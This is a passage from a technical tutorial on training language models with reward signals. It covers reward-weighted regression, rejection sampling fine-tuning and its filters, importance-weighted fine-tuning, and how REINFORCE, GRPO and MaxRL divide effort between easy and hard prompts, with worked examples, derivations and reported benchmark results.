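A small β makes a few samples dominate the fit. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each sample. It equals the number of samples if all the weights are the same, and it approaches 1 if a single sample dominates. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses it to monitor language-model training on samples from out-of-date policies. The weights in that setting are probability ratios multiplied over all the tokens of an answer, so long answers can have extreme weights. Reward weights do not have this problem because they depend only on the final score.

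For large batches from π0 in the example, the effective sample size is:

| β | Weight of B relative to A | Weight of D relative to A | Effective share of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 2,981 | 3.7% |

At β = 0.25, a batch of 100 answers carries about as much information as four equally weighted ones, and the result depends mainly on how often the rare answer D happens to appear. The target probability of D is 0.74. An exact fit to the batch would give D a probability of zero if it never appears, about 0.58 if it appears once, and about 0.87 if it appears five times. The chance that it never appears is 13%.

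The effective sample size of a single batch can also be misleadingly high, because it can detect a sample that dominates but not an important answer that the batch missed. At β = 0.25, the batch A, A, B, B has an effective size of 2.1 out of 4, or 52%, because D is missing.

Several rounds at a higher temperature can reach the same target while wasting far fewer samples. Four exact rounds at β = 1 lead to the same distribution as one round at β = 0.25, and the effective share is about 70% or more in each of the four. Each round makes D more common, so the next round no longer depends on a few rare samples of it. To end at a chosen temperature β, a developer can run k rounds at temperature kβ and then stop. Sampling only from π0 keeps the anchor without planning the rounds in advance, but at β = 0.25 it takes about 27 samples to obtain one effective sample.

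### Clipping the weights and choosing β

Peng and colleagues capped every weight at 20 because very large weights could make the gradients explode. The cap increases the effective sample size but changes the target. It is equivalent to capping the reward, or the advantage if there is a baseline, at β ln 20, or about 3β. In the example at β = 0.25, this caps the reward at 0.75, so B, C and D get the same weight. The effective share rises from 3.7% to 46%, and D's probability in the target falls from 0.74 to 0.05.

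Clipping helps here because D's score is wrong. If D were the best answer, clipping would remove most of its weight advantage. Clipping also makes the result depend on the baseline, even within a single prompt. If we first subtract the mean reward of 0.42, B keeps its full weight of 10 under the same limit, D is capped at 20, and D's probability becomes 0.09. A developer who reports clipped weights should therefore also report the baseline.

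No value of β suits every reward. In AWR, a β of 0.05 worked across the robot tasks. *wd1* keeps its weight scale at 1 and reports that much more extreme weights could lower accuracy on grade-school math problems. A KL limit like MPO's is easier to reuse with a different reward model. Without a KL limit, developers can standardize the rewards, try several values of β on a stored batch, and compare the effective sample sizes before training.

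### What positive weights cannot do

With only positive weights, the loss never directly lowers an answer's probability, so a bad answer becomes less likely only because others gain more. In the batch A, A, B, D at β = 1, the two A's together have 17% of the total weight. An exact fit to the batch would therefore cut A's probability from 0.60 to 0.17, even though both A's have positive weights. C's probability would fall to zero because the batch did not include it. A policy-gradient step with the batch's mean reward as its baseline would leave C's logit unchanged, because the advantages in the batch sum to zero.

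If all four draws are the wrong answer A, the batch contains no better answer to gain probability at A's expense. The policy-gradient step is zero, but reward-weighted regression trains on all four draws and makes A more likely. Subtracting a baseline does not help, since each draw still has a weight of exp(0) = 1. On average, batches with better answers cancel this harm, but a model that rarely succeeds on a prompt produces few such batches.

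*wd1* addresses this problem by adding a second set of weights that push low-scoring answers down. Training still reinforces bad answers in an all-bad group if the positive weights dominate, and unlearns good answers in an all-good group if the negative weights do. Balancing the two equally was the most robust setting in its Sudoku tests. However, negative weights can make training unstable, as Liu and colleagues found in *RIFT*. A simpler remedy is to leave out of the batch any group whose answers all score the same, since those scores don't show which answer is better.

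## Rejection sampling fine-tuning: training only on the samples that pass

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is reward-weighted regression with weights of 0 and 1. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. A developer has to decide which samples pass, how many to draw per prompt, whether each round trains the original model or the latest one, and how long to train before drawing new samples. The filter largely determines the target of a single round. The other choices mostly affect how close the model gets to that target and what repeated rounds produce.

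### The filter and its target

Let a be the acceptance probability, the chance that one answer drawn from π0 passes. If the filter keeps every answer above a fixed threshold, the kept answers follow the distribution

p(y) = π0(y)/a for answers that pass, and 0 for all others

This is the reference model conditioned on passing. Fine-tuning maximizes the average log-probability of the kept samples, Σ p(y) ln π(y). To see what that does, write out the forward KL divergence:

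KL(p || π) = Σ p(y) ln p(y) − Σ p(y) ln π(y)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximum likelihood on the kept samples minimizes the forward KL from p. A model that fits them exactly ends at p. Every passing answer is then 1/a times as likely as before, so the distance from the reference model is

KL(p || π0) = −ln a

In the worked example, a threshold of 1 accepts B, C and D, so a = 0.40 and the distance is 0.92 nats. D's probability rises by a factor of 2.5, the same as B's and C's, because acceptance doesn't depend on how far a score exceeds the threshold.

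There is no β to set, so the acceptance probability determines how far the model moves. A filter that half the answers pass moves it 0.69 nats, and one that a thousandth of them pass moves it 6.9. This distance has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. If two prompts have acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average distance is 1.20 nats, but using the overall acceptance rate of 0.5 would give 0.69.

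Other filters have other targets. For one exact round on the example prompt:

| Filter | A | B | C | D | True quality | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best of each group of 4 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Top quarter of a large pool | 0 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Score of at least 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.91 |

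The best-of-4 filter and the top-quarter filter both keep a quarter of the samples. But if all four samples in a group are the same answer, A, best-of-4 has to keep an A, while the top-quarter filter can take a better answer from elsewhere in the pool. If no two answers tie, keeping the top quarter gives a KL divergence from the original model of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for best-of-4.

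In practice the pool usually covers many prompts. Keeping the top fraction of samples, or those above a fixed threshold, then requires scores that are comparable across prompts, as does rewind-and-repeat. With a reward model, keeping the best answer to each prompt is safer, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

A filter can also combine several tests. *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, samples from the latest checkpoint after reinforcement learning and keeps only problems that the model solves in some attempts but not all. A stronger model then grades the reasoning, since a correct answer can come from an unstable shortcut. The filtering reduced about a million candidates to 300,000. The first test changes which prompts the model trains on, while the second changes the target for each prompt to the model's output distribution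 conditioned on a correct answer and on reasoning that the grader rates highly.

As an easy check on any of these filters, Lambert suggests training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen samples. If the model trained on filtered samples does not beat it, the scores are not adding useful information.

### How many samples to draw

With a fixed threshold, drawing more samples per prompt reduces noise without changing the target. It also reduces the chance that a prompt contributes nothing, which is (1 − a)^n for n samples with acceptance probability a. When a is 2%, that chance is 55% at n = 30 and 2% at n = 192. With the best-of-n filter, the target depends on n, so drawing more samples also moves the model further from its starting point.

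Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common sampling temperatures. Touvron and colleagues found that after RLHF, a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for drawing 10 to 100 samples from their model, and they concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds. Changing the temperature changes the distribution the samples come from, so strictly the target is that distribution after filtering.

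Rejection sampling keeps fewer samples from hard prompts than from easy ones, even when every prompt gets the same number of draws. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 but only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples, and five problems yielded no correct answers. Yao and colleagues regard this bias as a departure from the EM derivation, which requires samples from the posterior of every prompt. They draw more samples for prompts with low acceptance rates, also accounting for gradient size, and report that training converges two to four times as fast.

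### Restart or continue

The early methods differ most clearly in what they keep and in which model each round trains.

| Method | What passes | What each round trains |
|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | Correct answers, some written with a hint | The original pretrained model |
| RAFT (2023) | The highest-scoring answer of several | The latest model |
| ReST (2023) | Answers above a threshold that rises | The latest model |
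| ReST-EM (2023) | Correct answers | The original model |
| Llama 2 (2023) | The highest-scoring answer of several | The base model, for each new version |

Yao and colleagues trace the general scheme to expert iteration, a 2017 reinforcement learning method. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", applied it to written reasoning, but used only the model's most likely answer instead of sampling. When that answer was wrong, STaR gave the model the correct result and prompted it for reasoning that led there. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that models given such hints often wrote faulty reasoning but still stated the right result, so a filter that checks only the result would keep those samples.

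In all five methods, later rounds sample from the latest model, so restarting the weights doesn't return the target to π0, as the comparison of fixed and moving priors showed. Restarting and continuing would give the same model if every round fitted its target exactly, but real fits are incomplete, so the choice matters.

### The Llama 2 pipeline

Touvron and colleagues trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2's chat models, and until the fourth they used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, they drew K answers to each prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and kept the highest-scoring one.

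After the fourth RLHF version, Llama 2 ran PPO on the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. PPO added an explicit KL penalty, which the filtering rounds lacked.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on the best of each K answers it produced. Because those answers came from a different, stronger model, neither −ln a nor the best-of-n formula limits how far a small model moves from its own starting point.

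The reward model also changed between rounds, as Touvron and colleagues collected new preference data alongside each new version of the model. The results below for repeated rounds assume a fixed reward, so they only loosely describe a pipeline like this one.

### How far to train each round

Lambert notes that no developer has released clear details of the fine-tuning step. Chaudhry's experiment gives an idea of the range worth searching. Chaudhry trained for two, four and eight passes over the kept samples at each of three learning rates, then used a separate set of problems to choose among the nine combinations.

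Stopping early leaves the model between its starting point and the target. If training runs too long, the model can memorize its training samples, because it trains on a finite set drawn from the distribution p rather than on p itself. Good answers missing from that set then lose probability.

### What repeated rounds do

If the threshold is fixed and an answer always receives the same score, one exact round of training is enough, and further rounds don't change the model. Every answer from the new model passes, so the next target is the model itself. If the grader accepts an answer only some of the time, each round shifts the model further toward the answers that are accepted more often.

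**Keeping the best of n** samples continues to shift the model toward higher-scoring answers in every round, as long as some answers score higher than others. If F is the cumulative distribution of the scores, one round changes it to F^n, and the next changes it to (F^n)^n, or F^(n²). After k exact rounds, the model matches best-of-n^k applied to π0. Five rounds at n = 4 therefore match best-of-1024 but need only 20 draws per prompt. When ties are negligible, the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence from π0 of 0.64 nats after one of these rounds and 5.93 nats after all five.

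*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a limit that follows from this rule. One round can only make the model as good as best-of-n sampling from the model it started from, so further gains need more rounds. Sessa and colleagues use the rule to argue for a small n, because a large n magnifies errors in the estimated ranks and requires more compute for each training sample, and a few more rounds at a small n reach the same result.

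**Keeping the top fraction** is harsher. The top quarter of the top quarter is the top sixteenth, so k rounds keep the top 1/4^k of the original distribution. In the example, the probability of D, the worthless answer with the highest score, develops like this:

| Exact rounds | Score of at least 1 | Best of 4 | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
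| 3 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 |

With the best-of-4 filter, true quality peaks at 0.79 after the first round, then falls to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 over the next three. As with β in reward-weighted regression, the effect of n (here 4) is hard to judge without knowing the number of rounds.

**A rising threshold** keeps tightening the filter for as long as the developer raises it. If the first round requires a score of 1 and the second a score of 2, the acceptance probabilities are 0.40 and 0.05. Their product is 0.02, D's original probability, and the final distance is −ln 0.40 − ln 0.05 = 3.91 nats. A developer can therefore estimate the distance for each prompt by adding up −ln a over the rounds. Raising the threshold in stages also saves samples. An accepted answer takes 2.5 draws on average in the first round and 20 in the second, compared with 50 if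 the developer applies the higher threshold to π0 directly. ReST raises its threshold several times on one batch of samples before drawing a new batch.

*SIFR* (2026) describes a similar loop outside language modeling, for flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise, and warns that the loop collapses. Even when the target preserves the balance between equally good answers, finite samples make it drift from round to round.

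Mixing in winners from earlier rounds slows the policy's movement away from π0. Llama 2 used this method to fix a loss of rhyming ability. If each round in the example trains on equal shares of the best-of-4 winners from every round so far, D has a probability of 0.30 after three rounds instead of 0.73. Some of the winners still come from π0, so the old data weakly pulls the policy back toward it.

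### When the fit is incomplete

Suppose, as a crude model of incomplete training, that each round moves every probability only halfway from its starting value to the target. With a threshold of 1, a model that continues from the previous round has an acceptance rate of 0.70 after one round, 0.85 after two and 0.93 after three. Later rounds are now useful because they move the model closer to the target. A model that restarts from π0 each time has an acceptance rate of 0.70 after every round.

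With the best-of-4 filter, the same halfway training raises D's probability to 0.25 after three rounds if each round continues from the previous model, and to 0.18 if each round restarts from π0. With more rounds, D's probability approaches 1 if training continues, but levels off at 0.47 if it restarts, because half of every new model is still π0. Restarting therefore limits the distance from the original model only to the extent that training falls short of its target.

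Chaudhry's experiment shows how incomplete the fit can be in practice. Using 73 problems that the base model solved sometimes but not always, Chaudhry compared one round of 192 samples per prompt with three rounds of 64, which is the same total. Each later round started from the previous round's weights and drew new samples from that updated model. Accuracy on separate test problems was 66.9% after one round and 70.1% after three.

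With a right-or-wrong checker, a model that exactly fit the passing samples would pass 100% of the time on the training problems after one round, so the theory predicts no benefit there from later rounds. Later rounds did help, and the counts of kept samples indicate that this was because the fit was inexact. About 47% of the base model's samples passed, and the totals imply that roughly 60% passed in the second and third rounds, on the same problems the model had just trained on.

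The test result is weaker evidence. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so one round had not improved the score. Rerunning an evaluation on another machine could also change a score by up to 2.3 points, and the experiment covers only one artificial task and one small model.

### Why old samples give only a lower bound

Rejection sampling fine-tuning usually takes many gradient steps on one set of samples. As in reward-weighted regression, the first of them follows the gradient of expected reward. Later steps follow the gradient of something smaller. To see this, let R be 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, and write the expected reward as an average over the old samples:

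E_π[R] = E_π0[ u R ], where u = π(y)/π0(y)

For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting gives

E_π[R] ≥ E_π0[ R (1 + ln π(y) − ln π0(y)) ]

Only the term with ln π(y) changes during training, and it equals a · Σ p(y) ln π(y), the ordinary loss on the filtered samples with its sign reversed. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses this derivation to explain why training on filtered data works as well as it does. The derivation goes back to earlier work on robots. Its weakness, which the paper also points out, is that the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the model that produced the samples.

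The gap between the bound and the true expected reward can become very large. Both equal a at π0. After an exact fit, every passing answer has u = 1/a, so the bound is a(1 − ln a), while the true expected reward is 1. In the example, the bound is 0.77 with a threshold of 1 and 0.10 with a threshold of 2.

A loose bound can still be a good objective. If each answer either always passes or always fails, the distribution that maximizes the bound passes every time, so a model that can fit that distribution loses no expected reward. Problems arise when whether an answer passes depends partly on chance, or when the model cannot fit all the kept samples and has to compromise between them.

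Qin and Springenberg illustrate the first case with two levers. Pulling the left one succeeds half the time, pulling the right one always succeeds, and the old policy pulled each equally often. Two thirds of the successful pulls are on the right lever, so a model trained on them pulls it two thirds of the time and succeeds 5/6 of the time. The best policy would never pull the left lever. Filtering removes the left lever's failures, so their only trace in the data is that left pulls appear less often than before.

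New samples would fix this gradually. Each further round doubles the odds of the right lever, so the probability of the left lever falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9.

### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg get a similar effect without new samples. They introduce another distribution, q, and apply the inequality to π/q instead of π/π0:

E_π[R] ≥ E_π0[ (q(y)/π0(y)) R (1 + ln π(y) − ln q(y)) ]

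Training then multiplies each kept sample's loss by q(y)/π0(y). If q equals π0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If q equals the current policy, the bound is exact. Its gradient, with q held fixed, is then the policy gradient computed from old samples. In the two-lever example, the weights for the right lever grow until the policy always pulls it.

These weights are probability ratios, so they can become extreme for long answers. Qin and Springenberg therefore make q a delayed copy of the policy and limit each token's contribution. This makes the bound somewhat looser but training more stable.

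A tighter bound can also lose a useful property of the plain filter, which preserves the reference model's ratios between passing answers. In the example with a threshold of 1, ordinary fine-tuning leaves B 3.75 times as likely as C, as in the reference model. If q always equals the current policy, and a toy policy with one logit per answer takes very small exact steps, B is about 33 times as likely as C by the time 99% of answers pass. D has a probability of 0.6%, lower than under the plain filter, only because it was rare to begin with.

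Qin and Springenberg tested the method by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 selected reasoning examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, the method raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 56.7% to 66.7%, a gain of three problems out of 30, and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 60.6% to 64.1%. The score on another mathematics benchmark hardly changed. The examples came from another company's model whose probabilities were not available, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting model in place of π0 when computing the weights. The bound does not strictly apply to that setup, and the experiment provides little evidence about training on a model's own samples.

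*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the method as a baseline and found that it trained similarly to the paper's PPO-like alternative but ended with lower scores.

The reweighting can also reinforce itself, because answers that already have high probability under the model get larger weights, which makes them more likely still. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* analyzes a related method that weights each example by the model's current probability for it, and finds that training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. To counter this, it adds a penalty on KL(π0 || π). In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 10,000 medical examples, which were also demonstrations from outside the model, average accuracy on medical questions was 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% for the reweighted version and 42.0% for the reweighted version with the penalty. Adding the penalty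 to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 31.0%, so the gain came from combining the penalty with reweighting.

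## Right-or-wrong rewards: how each method divides its effort between easy and hard prompts

When a checker marks every answer right or wrong, the only thing to improve on a single prompt is the success rate p, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. In the worked example, a perfect checker would give B and C a reward of 1 and A and D a reward of 0, so p would be 0.38. On that prompt, the expected first steps of REINFORCE, GRPO and fine-tuning on correct answers would differ only in length. But training covers thousands of prompts that share one set of model parameters, so the length of each prompt's step determines how much the model learns from easy prompts and how much from hard ones.

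### One increasing function for each method

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that each of these methods climbs the average, over prompts, of some increasing function h(p). To see why, suppose a program draws M answers to a prompt, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by a weight, and averages the results. Let s be the number of correct answers among the other M − 1. A correct answer gets the weight b_s and a wrong one gets a_s. For a fixed s, one answer contributes on average

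a_s Σ ∇π(y) + (b_s − a_s) Σ_correct ∇π(y) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p

The first sum runs over all answers and is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1. The second runs over the correct answers, whose total probability is p. Averaging over s gives an expected update of w(p) ∇p, where

w(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) · C(M−1, s) · p^s (1−p)^(M−1−s)

and C(M−1, s) counts the ways to choose s answers from M − 1. Since ∇h(p) = h′(p) ∇p, the method climbs the function whose derivative is w.

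| Method | Weight on a correct answer | w(p) | h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | p |
| Averaging over each prompt's correct answers | M / number correct | (1 − (1−p)^M) / p | Nearly ln p |
| GRPO with a large group | (1 − p) / √(p(1−p)) | 1 / √(p(1−p)) | 2 arcsin √p |

The second row is rejection sampling fine-tuning with one step on each set of fresh samples. Its exact function for M samples is

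h_M(p) = ln p + H_M + Σ_{k>M} (1−p)^k / k

where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M is a constant and has no effect on training. The last sum keeps h_M finite at p = 0, where ln p falls to minus infinity, and it shrinks as M grows. A program can climb ln p exactly if it keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers, but at p = 0.01 that takes 100 draws per correct answer. Other weights give other functions. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, for example, it would approximately climb the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

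### Pooling the correct answers changes the objective

The result for rejection sampling depends on averaging within each prompt. Suppose a program instead draws n answers to each prompt, puts all the correct ones in a single pool and trains on the pool. A prompt supplies np correct answers on average, and their average gradient is ∇ln p. Its total contribution is therefore

np · ∇ln p = n ∇p

which is the REINFORCE step. Dividing the loss by the size of the pool rescales every prompt by the same amount, so it changes nothing. Dividing by each prompt's own number of correct answers removes the factor p and leaves ∇ln p.

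Published descriptions differ on whether the loss is averaged within each prompt or summed over the whole pool. Yao and colleagues average over each prompt's correct answers, as their EM derivation requires. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) write the RAFT loss as a sum over the whole pool, yet Davis and Recht cite that paper as an example of averaging within prompts. Anyone comparing RAFT results should therefore check how the code normalizes the loss.

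The match with REINFORCE holds only for the first step on new samples, because after that step p changes while each prompt's share of the loss stays fixed at its old success rate.

### Two prompts, one hard and one easy

The weight w(p) multiplies ∇p, which is usually small for a hard prompt. If each prompt had its own adjustable log-odds, the gradient of p would be p(1−p), which is 0.0099 for a hard prompt with p = 0.01 and 0.25 for an easier one with p = 0.5. The last two columns include the factor p(1−p).

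| Objective | w at p = 0.01 | w at p = 0.5 | Push on log-odds at p = 0.01 | Push on log-odds at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| arcsin √p (GRPO) | 10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| ln p | 100 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

REINFORCE pushes 25 times as strongly on the easier prompt as on the hard one, and GRPO pushes five times as strongly. Only the logarithm favors the hard prompt. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that REINFORCE and GRPO concentrate on prompts of medium difficulty, and warns that progress on hard prompts may stall.

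GRPO's weight also rises again as p approaches 1. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) criticizes this for overemphasizing solved prompts and proposes a weight that stays finite. The problem looks less serious in the table's last two columns, at least in this simple model. At p = 0.99, GRPO's weight is 10, but its push on the log-odds is only 0.10.

Maximizing ln p raises the success rate on hard prompts quickly at first, then slowly. With very small steps in the same model, REINFORCE and GRPO each take as long to raise a prompt's success rate from 1% to 50% as from 50% to 99%. With ln p, the second stretch takes 18 times as long as the first.

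These weights assume many samples per prompt. With fewer samples, both GRPO and averaging over correct answers come closer to REINFORCE:

| Answers per prompt | Averaging over correct answers: w at p = 0.01 and 0.5 | GRPO: w at p = 0.01 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 and 1.9 | 1.7 and 1.6 |
| 16 | 14.9 and 2.0 | 3.7 and 1.9 |
| 128 | 72 and 2.0 | 8.3 and 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 and 2 | 10 and 2 |

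With four answers per prompt, GRPO gives the two prompts almost the same weight. With M answers per prompt, GRPO's weight on any hard prompt is at most √(M−1), and the weight from averaging over correct answers is at most M.

### MaxRL: dividing by successes instead of samples

The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, called MaxRL, aims at ln p deliberately. Tajwar and colleagues argue that if a checker accepts only one final answer, p is the model's likelihood of that answer, and supervised learning normally maximizes the log of a likelihood. They expand the logarithm as

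ln p = −Σ_k (1−p)^k / k

Here (1−p)^k is the probability that k independent answers are all wrong. Its complement, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, is called pass@k. Taking gradients gives

∇ln p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where a correct answer may take many attempts.

For N sampled answers of which K are correct, REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K, and skips the prompt if K is zero. The average over correct answers has an expected value of ∇ln p whenever there is at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. The expected update is therefore

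∇p · (1 − (1−p)^N) / p

This is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the expansion. Drawing more samples reduces the noise in REINFORCE without changing its objective, while in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to ln p.

Davis and Recht's h_M is the same function as MaxRL's truncated objective, since H_M minus the first M terms of Σ (1−p)^k / k is the weighted sum of pass@k. Tajwar and colleagues nevertheless describe Davis and Recht's analysis as one of asymptotic limits and their own as exact for any number of samples. MaxRL adds the pass@k interpretation, a way to reduce noise, and experiments.

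To reduce noise, the practical version of MaxRL gives each answer an advantage of (r − r̄)/r̄, where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the mean reward of the prompt's answers. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 15 in MaxRL, 3.9 in GRPO and 0.94 in REINFORCE with a mean baseline. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets 1 in MaxRL and GRPO and 0.5 in REINFORCE. When every answer is wrong, the program skips the baseline too, so this version optimizes N − 1 terms instead of N.

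### Experiments with MaxRL

The first experiment used image classification, where a model can also be trained directly on ln p. The classifier started with a success rate of about 0.1%, equivalent to guessing randomly among 1,000 categories. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with very many samples. GRPO improved but stayed behind direct training on ln p, while MaxRL came close to it with 1,024 or more samples per image. Tajwar and colleagues caution that REINFORCE may have failed because training began from scratch.

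The next two experiments used a 3-million-parameter model that solves mazes and a 360-million-parameter language model trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Both runs in the table drew 128 answers per prompt. PKPO trains directly for pass@k, here with k = 16.

| Method | Maze pass@1 | Maze pass@256 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
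| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 51.6% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt, reached 27.5% and 48.5% on GSM8K. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. A developer who stopped after 10 passes would have preferred RLOO or GRPO. In separate maze runs, RLOO with 128 answers per prompt did worse than MaxRL with four.

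Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, sampling 16 answers per prompt for 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to get at least one correct answer on the same share of problems.

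*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a later comparison, is less favorable to MaxRL on single-answer accuracy. It tested REINFORCE and MaxRL in six settings that mixed different amounts of midtraining, the text-prediction stage that usually comes before reinforcement learning, into the run. MaxRL had higher coverage on mathematics in all six, but REINFORCE had slightly higher math accuracy in the setting with 2% midtraining (24.81% against 23.99%). REINFORCE also did better in all six settings on two sets of science questions and at predicting held-out text. MaxRL's advantage in coverage looks more reliable than its advantage in accuracy.

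### Beyond the logarithm

Developers can also choose objectives other than p and ln p. Zheng (2026) studies the weights w(p) = p^(−γ) in *RL2ML*, which give REINFORCE at γ = 0 and the logarithm at γ = 1. Values of γ above 1 favor hard prompts even more than ln p does. As with MaxRL, a limited number of samples gives a truncated version of the objective, and Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for this truncated objective.

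The estimator averages the gradients over a prompt's correct answers and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on K and N. The factor is K/N at γ = 0, always 1 at γ = 1, and (N+1)/(K+1) at γ = 2. With 16 answers per prompt, γ = 2 gives a factor of 8.5 to a prompt with one correct answer and 1.9 to a prompt with eight. The largest updates then depend on single lucky answers, which makes the gradient estimate noisier.

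Zheng compares values of γ by how much they improve the evaluation metric for a fixed distance moved in parameter space. Otherwise, an objective with larger weights may look better only because it takes larger steps. By this criterion, and ignoring noise, the best small step follows the gradient of the metric itself. REINFORCE follows that gradient for pass@1, and the weighting from Chow and colleagues' best-of-n training, which strongly favors hard prompts, follows it for pass@16. If training on ln p leads to higher pass@1, as in the maze and GSM8K experiments, the benefit must come from effects that build up over many steps, lower noise, or better transfer to new prompts.

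Zheng concludes that γ = 1 is a useful reference point but not the best choice in every case. Zheng supports this with theory and stylized examples, not training runs. *CurveRL* (2026) likewise derives the best prompt weights from the developer's chosen utility function, and it describes MaxRL's maximum-likelihood justification as heuristic.

### What wrong answers add

The weight w(p) depends only on b_s − a_s, the difference between the weights on correct and wrong answers. Training only on correct answers with a weight of 1 therefore has the same expected effect in the first step as training only on wrong answers with a weight of −1. Any benefit from adding wrong answers must come from less noise or from the effects of taking several steps on the same samples.

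Xiong and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems. In each iteration, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts and scored each answer +1 or −1. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, and RAFT++ added PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Plain REINFORCE used the +1 and −1 scores without a baseline. They tuned each method separately and measured average accuracy over three math benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem.

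| Method | Uses wrong answers? | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | Not reported |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes, on prompts with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ scored within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, although it ignored every wrong answer. Adding the ratio and clipping to RAFT had a larger effect, raising the score on Qwen by 3.8 points. RAFT with the ratio but without clipping scored lower than plain RAFT, perhaps because a few answers with extreme ratios caused very large updates.

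RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Its entropy fell much faster than GRPO's, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of exploration. To test this, they raised the upper clipping limit on Llama from 1.2 to 1.28, which leaves more room for unlikely tokens to gain probability. Entropy became more stable, and the model did better late in training.

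To find out why GRPO beat plain REINFORCE, they changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model:

- Leaving out prompts whose four answers were all wrong brought the largest gain in reward.
- Leaving out prompts whose answers were all correct helped little.
- Leaving out both kinds gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy. This version is Reinforce-Rej.
- Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing.
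- Subtracting the mean reward alone did not improve reward, and the model moved further from its starting point.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. These prompts can harm training in REINFORCE without a baseline, because all four answers get a weight of −1 and the model gets no example of a correct answer.

With scores of +1 and −1, the weight on ∇p is 2 for every prompt. Leaving out groups of four answers that are all wrong reduces it to 2 − (1−p)³, which is 1.03 at p = 0.01 and 1.88 at p = 0.5. This shifts effort toward easier prompts, so the improvement did not come from more attention to hard ones. It more likely came from removing noise.

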